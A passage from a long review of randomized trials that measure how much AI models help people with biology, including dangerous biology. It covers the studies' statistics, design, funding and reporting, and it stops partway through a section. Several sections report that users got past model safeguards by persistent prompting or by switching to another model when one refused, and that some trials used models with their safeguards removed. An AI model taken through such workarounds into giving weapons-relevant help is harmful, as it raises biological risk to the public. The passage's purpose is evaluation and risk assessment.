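In the first three pairs, the computer trial's ratio is above the entire laboratory interval. The cell culture comparison is slightly unfair because 55% of the control arm succeeded, so no treatment could have quadrupled the success rate. The odds ratio for AI's advantage at cell culture was about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5, which is still entirely below the computer trial's 4.16.

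The last pair agrees, perhaps by coincidence. The control arm did well on Long-Form Virology after reading a paper the organisers supplied, but the laboratory participants had no such help.

In the laboratory trial, AI users chose the right cloning materials about as often as the control group, even though that step required no hands-on skill. A lack of hands-on skill therefore cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

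The most likely explanation is that Zhang's participants started with well-posed questions. Experts had written the questions and included the relevant details, and four of the sets also listed possible answers. A novice could paste a question into a chatbot, and about 80% of the LLM arm's entries mentioned asking a model for the answer directly. Hong's participants had to work out what to ask, often without knowing which details mattered.

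Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that novices can get expert-level answers to expert-written questions, but we can infer little from it about how many more of them would succeed at an experiment. The answers themselves may be useful to someone with better lab skills. According to the summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, the team tested AI-written protocols in real laboratories and they worked. That supports the worry about skilled people who follow AI's instructions, but it does not show that novices could do the same.

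### What participants said about safeguards

The models in Zhang's trial kept their safeguards, whereas Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers. According to the abstract, 89.6% of Zhang's participants "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information, which could serve either research or an attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce this use of the models.

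The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. After each task, participants wrote a short reflection. The suggested prompts asked about getting stuck, the models' strengths and weaknesses, and moments when a model was unhelpful, but not specifically about safeguards. An LLM then labelled 10.4% of the LLM arm's reflections as reporting trouble with safety filters. The other 89.6% include reflections from people who never thought to mention the subject.

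The percentage fits 69 out of 77, but the trial had only 57 participants, so the analysis must have counted some of them more than once, perhaps once for each task set.

The labels may also be unreliable. "LLM refusal" appears on 25% of the LLM arm's entries and on 22% of the control arm's, although the control arm had no LLM. Either the label covers something besides refusals or the labelling went wrong.

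The high scores are better evidence that safeguards did not stop people, because novices could not have gained so much from models that kept refusing. But many of the questions test knowledge that a legitimate scientist would need, so it is not clear that models should have refused them. Some safeguards did respond to a more worrying task, as two models refused most Long-Form Virology prompts. Novices could switch to another model when one refused, so any single company's safeguards matter less.

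Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, which prompt people to look elsewhere. In the laboratory trial, confident but wrong advice about cloning unintentionally led many novices into dead ends. Giving wrong answers deliberately would also mislead honest researchers who asked similar questions.

### Who paid, and who stood to gain

Neither the paper's acknowledgements nor Scale Labs' account names an outside funder. Scale AI probably paid for the trial, with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley contributing their time. Nothing suggests that a philanthropic grant paid for it directly.

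The computer-based trial was probably cheap. If the published numbers of people per task are for each arm, and everyone had used all the time allowed, participants' pay would have come to about $88,000. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million in total.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells testing to AI developers. The paper calls for more interactive testing of the kind the trial used, and a finding that ordinary benchmarks are not enough could bring the company work. But the paper also reports that safeguards built by the company's potential customers are failing, which they are unlikely to welcome.

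SecureBio has a different stake. Its staff helped write some of the tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so they have a reason to believe that high scores matter. Hong and colleagues, whose trial found no significant uplift, thank three of Zhang's SecureBio co-authors for their help. One of them, Jasper Götting, sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough to count in the supporting analysis. Scale AI helped Active Site with recruitment, LLM training and daily operations. With so many people involved in both studies, the results are more likely to differ because of the tasks than because of different views about the danger.

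## Trials run or commissioned by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested how much their own models help people with dangerous biology, and OpenAI also supplied models for a trial at a US government laboratory. Companies have a motive to find a small effect in these trials, because a large one is a reason to restrict their products. When GitHub tested Copilot, by contrast, a large effect was good for sales. Companies also have a good reason to keep parts of the biology trials secret, because the test materials could help an attacker.

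### OpenAI's study with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out six days after RAND announced its null result. It describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4.

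The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version. Some students spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or analyse data.

Gryphon Scientific, which had also supplied participants for RAND's exercise, wrote five tasks covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Each task involved a different process and a different biological agent, so that nobody could learn a complete method by taking part. Walsh described the study as covering a single threat scenario, which is not quite right.

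A Gryphon expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether its writer had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the scores. Accuracy measured whether the answer included all the key steps, and completeness whether it included the practical details. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, because a real attempt would have failed there. Walsh pointed out that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

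| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

People with GPT-4 were no faster and did not find the tasks easier. Innovation scores were low in every arm. The gain in completeness may be partly due to writing style, since models produce long answers and people searching the web do not always write down every detail they find.

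The students and experts used different models, which could explain why the experts gained more. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain therefore does not show that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners.

OpenAI's study was small partly because of its cost. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour, so five hours from each of 50 experts would cost $25,000, not counting security, software and grading. OpenAI also wanted few participants because in every trial of this kind, more people learn where to find dangerous information.

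### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant. The second conclusion depends on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests.

OpenAI compared the arms on five measures for each of five tasks in both groups, which makes 50 tests. If it corrected for all 50, the significance threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, the measured gap would then have to be about 0.93 standard deviations to count as significant, rather than about 0.47 without the correction.

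OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the accuracy result would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy, without a correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the right test. He said the Bonferroni correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries many unrelated comparisons and reports the one that worked. He considered OpenAI's study to have one obvious question, whether access to an LLM makes people more accurate.

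Marcus was right that 50 separate tests were a poor way to answer that question. OpenAI does not report choosing a primary endpoint in advance. If it had registered total accuracy as its main outcome, there would have been little to dispute.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which happens one time in 32. But the same 25 people in each group did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include abler people would tend to lead on all of them. He also noted that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, its users would still get at least four of those five successes about 17% of the time.

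OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Marcus, but its original post partly answers him. In it, OpenAI warned that significance tests are designed to avoid false positives, while a false negative may be worse when the question is whether a model is dangerous. That is a good argument against the correction. A company worried about missing a real danger should have put the uncorrected result in its main text, not in a footnote.

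### The Los Alamos pilot

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced that they would study AI's effect on practical laboratory skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). OpenAI was still developing a hands-on laboratory test, possibly the one planned with Los Alamos, when it released o1-preview two months later, and it relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

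*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, and five had only the internet. According to Los Alamos, the laboratory designed the experiment and funded it from its own research budget, while OpenAI provided the models and advice on how they worked.

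The participants had three days to get harmless bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try again.

| | Internet only (5 people) | ChatGPT o1 and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 | 3 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues give the overall result as 60% against 80%, from the second row. However, they had defined success as detecting proinsulin, which gives 40% against 60%. Either way, the arms differ by one person. The gap on the first attempt is larger, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Because only one person in the control arm succeeded on the first attempt, all five people with ChatGPT would have had to succeed for the result to be statistically significant.

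The second attempt is also a poor test of AI because a specialist briefly guided participants beforehand. During the first attempt, staff also helped people who got stuck.

Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with uplift. They think a pilot can show that such measurements are possible and reveal where people struggle. In early sessions, for example, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The final version avoided this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that models could refuse to give instructions for particular laboratory equipment, which might hinder novice attackers.

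They go further and argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. Watching people closely is a good way to learn how AI helps or misleads them, but variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, not to give up the comparison.

They suggest an AI arm of about 100 people if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such case is only about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a single success would not show that AI had caused it.

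They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can do without AI. This works if AI helps a great deal, but a small benefit would be hard to detect, as in Active Site's trial.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic reported a trial much closer to RAND's in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document describing the models' tests and risks. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

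| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a multiple of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. This trial could not have produced a multiple of 5, because a perfect plan scores 100%, which is only 4 times 25%. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the gap between the scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the gap could not exceed 75 points. The trial could therefore suggest that a model was safe or leave the question open, but it could not have shown by these criteria that the model was dangerous.

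Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, a score of 70%, but the trial was too small to be sure of that. Anthropic does not explain what its ± figures mean. The 95% confidence interval for the multiple is roughly 1.7 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, or roughly 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% intervals. Both ranges extend well above 2.8.

The multiple also depends on the rubric. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the figure fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. That drop is larger than the gap between Opus 4's score and the threshold.

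Anthropic does not mention random assignment or blind grading in its description of the trial, though OpenAI used both in 2024. Anthropic calls the trial "controlled", so it may have assigned people to groups at random, but this is not clear. The 2.53 figure could be too high if more capable people ended up in the Opus group, or if Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from that group.

Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) nevertheless presents the trial as an important update to RAND's null result and emphasises how much models had improved since 2023. Better models are a likely reason for the difference, but RAND's teams also had to use models with the safeguards on.

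The same article describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols with or without Claude. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. It then helped sponsor a larger study, apparently Active Site's trial, through the Frontier Model Forum. Most of Active Site's participants failed at the harder tasks with or without AI, so the pilot probably gave an optimistic picture of novices because its protocols were easy.

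### How the trial fed the May 2025 decision

Anthropic released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, stricter safeguards that it had not used before. They include safety classifiers and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy requires it to strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it.

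Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar, but that Opus 4 came too close for the company to rule it out. Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 was within the trial's threshold, but the interval was so wide that Anthropic was right not to rely on such a narrow pass.

Other tests gave similar results. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Working alone on two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, and 0.72 on the other, in the uncertain range. A test of weapons knowledge was more reassuring, as Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions, below the threshold of 27.

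Anthropic had also started work on the protections before Opus 4 because it expected future models to need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The trial influenced when the company used the protections, but it was not why the company developed them.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asks whether these evaluations support Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. They do support it on the grounds Anthropic gave, which were that it could not clearly rule out the risk and that the step was "precautionary and provisional". They would not support a claim that Opus 4 enables novices to build a biological weapon.

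An imprecise trial leads to more safeguards under a rule like Anthropic's, because the company has to show that a model is safe, but a company that adds safeguards only after a significant result would add none. OpenAI's 2024 study, with its corrected threshold, fits the second approach better, although OpenAI did not use it to decide on a release. OpenAI has since taken a more cautious position, and in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* it rejects waiting for a biological threat event before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

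### What the companies published

| Trial | What was published | What was withheld or left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Detailed method, raw data to download, average gains, exact version of the standard model (gpt-4-0613) | Tasks and full rubrics, and confidence intervals in the text |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Materials and method, every participant's result on each day, model name (ChatGPT o1) | Confidence intervals, participants' chat logs, exact task instructions |
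| Anthropic planning trial, 2025 | Short description, average scores with an unexplained ± figure, thresholds, model names | Rubric, plans, how people were assigned to groups |
| Anthropic laboratory pilot, 2024 | Number of participants and a summary of the result | Scores, protocols, the version of Claude |

Security is a good reason to withhold tasks, rubrics and plans, since a detailed rubric for a weapons plan is close to a set of instructions. It does not justify leaving out a confidence interval or the method of assigning people to groups, both of which Anthropic could have added to its system card in two sentences.

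### Human evidence behind the 2026 models

Both companies have raised their assessments of biological risk since their first trials, based only partly on trials with people. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. It omitted OpenAI's GPT-4 study, presumably because the study was too old to count.

Anthropic has continued to run human trials, and reported a virology trial for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. Participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. In a second exercise, on catastrophic scenarios, graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

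These figures suggest that Mythos Preview was more helpful than its predecessors, but they compare the models only with each other, not with the internet alone. Of the two predecessors, Opus 4.6 is newer, yet its users made more critical failures. It may have been less helpful for this task, or the difference may have come from chance or from who was in each group. If chance can produce a gap of one failure, the gap of 2.3 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks.

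In 2025, Anthropic was asking whether Claude could help people who had basic technical training. By the time it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it was also asking whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. After several evaluations with people and automated tests, it concluded that the model could not. The second question is harder to test in a trial because few people have the relevant expertise and nobody can safely check whether a novel weapon would work.

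For some other models, Anthropic argues by comparison. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not go beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that it is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If a stronger model has passed a trial, it is reasonable to skip a new one for a weaker model. This assumes that a model with lower overall ability is also less helpful with biology, which need not be true.

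There is less public evidence from human trials of OpenAI's 2026 models. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of one of them without human participants, mainly by having the model answer questions. The models often steered risky requests towards safer answers, but SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get around this. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. These tests do not establish whether OpenAI ran its own human trials.

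## Why the results differ: design choices compared

The trials disagree about how much AI helps, but they also gave different people different work and measured it in different ways.

| Trial | Who took part | What chance assigned to AI | Comparison | Outcome | Sample | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning, RAND | Researchers | Teams | Internet only | Judges' score for a plan, 1 to 9 | 12 teams | 0.22 points lower (p = 0.64) |
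| Threat planning, OpenAI | Biologists and students | People | Internet only | Accuracy out of 10 | 100 people | +0.88 for biologists, +0.25 for students |
| Weapon planning, Anthropic | People hired by contractors | Not stated | Internet only | Rubric score for a plan | 8 to 10 people per group | 63% against 25% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Laboratory biology, Hong and colleagues | Novices | People | Internet only | Success at all three core tasks | 153 people | 5.2% against 6.6% |
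| Biology at the computer, Zhang and colleagues | Novices | People for coding; questions alternated in a fixed order | Internet only | Right answers | 57 people | 4.16 times the odds of a right answer |
| Replication games | Researchers | Teams | No AI | Published results reproduced | 68 teams in these two arms | 91% against 94% |
| Translation, Merali | Professionals | People | No AI | Time per text | 300 people | 31% less time |
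| Office tasks, Merali | Professionals | People | No AI | Time, and grade out of 7 | Over 500 people | 9% less time (not significant), 0.6 points higher |
| Web server, Copilot experiment | Freelance programmers | People | No Copilot | Time | 95 people | 56% less time |
| Software projects, Becker and colleagues | Experienced developers | Tasks | No AI | Time | 16 people, 246 tasks | 19% more time |
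| Software projects, METR's second trial | Developers | Tasks | No AI | Time | 57 people, over 800 tasks | 18% less (returning) and 4% less (new), neither significant |

The large gains came mostly from short, self-contained work, such as answering a written question, translating a text or coding a small server. Anthropic's planning trial is the exception, but it was small. No two trials differ in only one respect, so comparing them cannot show which design choice caused a gap. Comparisons within a single trial are better evidence, but few exist.

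### Novices and experts

Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI helped less experienced workers more. In Merali's study, slower translators also gained more from larger models than faster ones did. Beginners have more room to improve, and experts may already be quicker than the tool.

A beginner gains only if the model covers the parts of the job that the beginner cannot do. Becker and colleagues mention an economic framework in which AI lowers the cost of prediction, so who benefits depends on the work left for people. Merali's translators only had to check a draft translation between two languages they knew. Active Site's novices had to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and handle the cells themselves. Hong and colleagues think this may be why their result differs from demonstrations in which AI sped up trained researchers.

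If they are right, people with some laboratory training could gain more than complete beginners. Their trial could not test this well, because 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience.

Researchers also often study substitutes for the people they want to learn about. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how lawyers use AI but recruited law students, because lawyers' time was too expensive. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit real attackers.

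### People, teams or tasks

When researchers randomize tasks, each person serves as their own comparison, which is how METR got a usable estimate from 16 developers. But work in one condition can affect work in the other. Suppose novices would get 3% of questions right without ever seeing a model, but learning from the model on other questions raises this to 5%. If they get 18% right with the model, the gain appears to be 3.6-fold when it is really sixfold. People can also withhold tasks from the study, as they did in METR's second trial.

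Randomizing people avoids both problems, but participants may share the model's answers with each other. Active Site put the two arms in separate rooms. Randomizing teams keeps such sharing inside the team but leaves fewer data points, which is one reason RAND's result was so imprecise.

Zhang's ten generalists switched between working with and without AI in a fixed order instead of a random one, so they could have chosen easier questions for one condition. The rules for picking questions left little room for this, and such choices could hardly explain an effect as large as theirs.

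### Set tasks and people's own work

When researchers set the task, everyone does the same one and participants cannot withhold it. But what the researchers include in the task can create or remove uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key research paper in the one set of biology tasks where LLMs provided no benefit. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur and colleagues used files that ran after small changes, so 94% of teams without AI succeeded.

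A task set by researchers usually covers only one way of reaching a goal. One of Paskov's interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Studying participants' own work captures more of what they normally do, but they choose which parts of it the researchers see.

### Partial credit and complete success

Scoring can change the size of an effect several times over even when people do exactly the same thing. Most of Zhang's virology questions asked participants to pick out all the true statements from a list of four to ten, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Novices scored 0.051 without LLMs and 0.277 with them, 5.4 times as much.

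For illustration, suppose every question had five statements and people judged each one independently. A novice who judges 55% of statements correctly gets 0.55⁵, or 5.0%, of the questions right. One who judges 77.4% correctly gets 0.774⁵, or 27.8%. Those percentages almost exactly match the published scores, but the share of statements judged correctly rises 1.4-fold with the model's help.

Requiring complete success therefore magnifies uplift when AI helps a little at every step, but hides it when AI helps at most steps and misleads people at one. In the laboratory, AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but slightly fewer of them finished the core sequence.

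Complete success is a closer measure of the danger because an attacker needs the whole sequence to work, but partial credit gives a more precise estimate and shows where AI helps. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a partial score, the number of changes needed to turn an answer into the right one, and the LLM arm did better on that too.

### Hours and weeks

RAND's participants could work for up to 80 hours and Active Site's for 156, and neither trial found a significant benefit on its main outcome. Merali's translators spent about ten minutes on each text, and the Copilot programmers typically needed under three hours. The longer trials also involved harder work, so this comparison does not show that practice makes AI less useful.

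A long trial also gives the control arm time to catch up. Active Site's AI users succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. If AI only saves people those six days, a trial that stops early will show a large gap in success rates, and one that continues until everyone has finished will show none.

The trials also gave people different amounts of training in using AI, one hour in the replication games and four in Active Site's trial. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI.

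### Capability and the skill of using it

In his post for METR, Luca Righetti argues that a trial like Active Site's measures a combination of the most a model can do and how well the participants can draw it out. The second part, called elicitation, can improve after a model's release.

Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI, and 40% would succeed if they used a model perfectly. Participants with a few hours of training might get a quarter of that 30-point gain, so a trial would measure a success rate of 17.5%. If people later learn to get three quarters of the gain, the rate rises to 32.5% with the same model. A company that relied on the trial would have underestimated the risk.

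One of Paskov's interviewees made the same distinction. A trial shows how well people use AI for a task now, but a safety decision depends on how well they will use it over the next few years.

Zhang's data partly support this worry. On most of the sets where the researchers tested models alone, the best model beat the novices who used models, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Outside developers can also build on a model. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer system trained for biology, which makes fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols.

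But there is not always much to gain from better elicitation. On Zhang's human pathogen test, novices with models scored as well as the models alone. In Active Site's trial, heavier users of AI did not clearly do better than lighter users. When a model recommends the wrong DNA fragments, a more skilful user may still get a wrong answer. To separate the effect of poor elicitation from the models' own limits, a trial would need an extra arm of people with much more training in using AI.

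### Why a trial may overstate real use

Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, including ready-made DNA fragments, and had participants' DNA sequenced within a day. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A person working alone might give up much sooner.

These conditions raise the success rate in both arms, so they exaggerate how many more people would succeed with AI in the real world, but not necessarily the risk ratio. Suppose AI raises success in a supplied laboratory from 10% to 25%, but only one novice in ten could set up such a laboratory. If AI does not help with the setup, the real rates are 1% and 2.5%. The ratio is still 2.5, but AI adds 1.5 successes per hundred people instead of 15. If AI does help with the setup, the trial leaves out that part of its effect and underestimates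 the ratio.

Participants know whether they have AI, and those who expect it to help may work harder. That could inflate the measured effect, although they would presumably also work harder outside a trial. Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real effect on biology.

### What 16 practitioners ran into

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025, and published a revised paper in May 2026. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, and 14 worked at institutions in the United States. Three co-authors had worked on trials compared here, Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal on Active Site's and Ella Guest on RAND's, so the paper is partly an account of the field by people who work in it.

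**Models change during a trial.** Paskov and colleagues consider this the problem most specific to AI, since a drug does not normally change during testing. One expert noticed that a model refused far more requests after an update. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of model versions. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same arm receive different treatments.

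New models came out during several trials. Active Site's AI users got two, the second only four days before the end. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang's data collection, though only 11% of participants used it. One participant in METR's first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that later models were far more capable than those available in February 2025. The developer could believe that AI had slowed them down at first but found it much harder to believe by the time of writing. Developers in that trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed, so this impression is weak evidence.

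Control participants may secretly use AI, which shrinks the measured uplift. The meaning of "no AI" is also changing as companies build AI into ordinary software, and three trials had slightly different control arms as a result. Active Site blocked the AI summaries in search engines. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to avoid the summaries by using Google's "Web" tab. METR allowed search engines in its first trial, although some of them use AI in the background.

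One expert called a related danger the "boiling frog" problem. If each new model is compared with an internet that already includes last year's AI, every trial may find a small uplift while the total effect becomes very large.

Paying participants for good results makes them try as hard as a real user would, but it also gives the control arm a reason to use AI secretly. Zhang and colleagues paid most of their written-task participants by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and argued that this left little reason to cheat.

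**Users differ in skill.** If one arm happens to include more people who are skilled with AI, the difference between the arms partly reflects their skill. The experts suggested measuring skill beforehand and balancing it between the arms, or training everyone. They also proposed that AI companies give researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study, which only the companies can do.

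### What reporting standards would have caught

Medical researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades. Many use CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomized trial must include, and SPIRIT, a companion checklist for the trial plan. Both have versions for medical AI, but those are written for products that stay the same throughout the trial.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts such standards into 33 guidelines for trials of AI. Following several of them would have exposed gaps in the trials above.

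| Guideline | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Describe how people were assigned | Anthropic did not say whether it used chance |
| State who knew the assignments | RAND did not say whether its judges knew which plans came from teams with an LLM |
| Choose one primary outcome in advance | OpenAI tested many outcomes, which led to the dispute over its correction |
| Explain changes to the registered plan | Merali registered 16 models and five professions but reported 13 and three |
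| Give the effect in its original units | Zhang's abstract gives "4.16× more accurate" but not the rise from about 5% to over 17% |

Good reporting does not fix a weak design. Hong and colleagues state that their trial meets the CONSORT 2025 reporting guidelines, but it was still too small. METR openly described the missing tasks in its second trial, but the tasks were still missing.

Kelly and colleagues also propose a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. Neither METR's 19% slowdown (p-value of about 0.03) nor the gap in major errors in the replication games (0.006) would meet it. With 80% power, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants.

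One recommendation is to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better estimate. With the stricter significance threshold of 0.005, a two-arm trial would then need roughly 330 to 590 people by the usual formula, while the median study that Paskov's interviewees discussed had 110. That threshold makes sense for a company advertising a productivity gain, but it is a poor fit for tests of dangerous capabilities, where missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm.

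Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research and that small teams may struggle to follow them all.

Secrecy is the other obstacle. Some of Paskov's interviewees suggested that expert boards could review sensitive studies and decide who may see which details. Active Site had a similar board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which authorised publication.

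### Righetti's proposal for regular trials

Righetti wants a trial perhaps twice a year to check whether companies' benchmarks still predict what people can do. Models used to score below experts on benchmarks, which made them seem unlikely to be dangerous advisers. They now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice could do anything with the model. He also suggests a continuous trial that would recruit new participants as new models appear.

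He argues that money is not the main barrier. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but it loses much of its value once models outscore the experts on it, which soon happens. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

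Finding people who can run a trial is the harder part. Active Site's team of four had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit the participants and manage the laboratory work. Righetti considers good operations staff especially scarce. He helped run the trial, and his post advertises jobs at Active Site, but the account of the work is credible.

But he may understate the cost. One such trial costs nearly as much as the $2 million that Open Philanthropy granted in total under its 2023 call on AI's impacts, and Active Site's trial was still too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Two imprecise trials a year would provide little evidence on whether benchmark scores predict what novices can do.

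Righetti names three situations in which the plan fails:

- The developer cannot reverse the release, as with open-weight models.
- The harm that could happen between trials is too great to accept.
- The next trial is too far away.

The plan also depends on having safeguards ready before a trial finds a problem. Righetti thinks recent filters for chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that starts building them after a worrying result would have to leave the model available without them for those months or withdraw it.

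## How null and negative results changed forecasts and risk judgements

In August 2025, while the laboratory trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, to collect forecasts of the result. The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate. After the trial found no significant benefit, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak.

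### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what share of participants in each trial arm would succeed at all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gap in points | Ratio |
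|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The gaps and ratios here are calculated from the group medians, so they may differ from what a typical person in each group expected. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they misjudged novices rather than AI. They expected 30 in 100 novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. They also expected the smallest ratio between the success rates with and without AI.

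A 95% confidence interval for the gap between the trial's arms runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the full sample's forecast of 15 points and just excludes the superforecasters' forecast of 8. But the interval for the ratio between the arms reaches 2.62, so it includes all three forecast ratios. The trial contradicted the prediction that a quarter of AI users would succeed, but not the prediction that AI would double a low success rate.

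Parry and colleagues found that the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts, but the evidence is modest. None of their four comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and the closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI arm (p = 0.065). When they drew repeated random samples from their respondents, the order of the groups held in more than 75% of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that a different set of experts would have changed it.

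### A small fall in estimated risk

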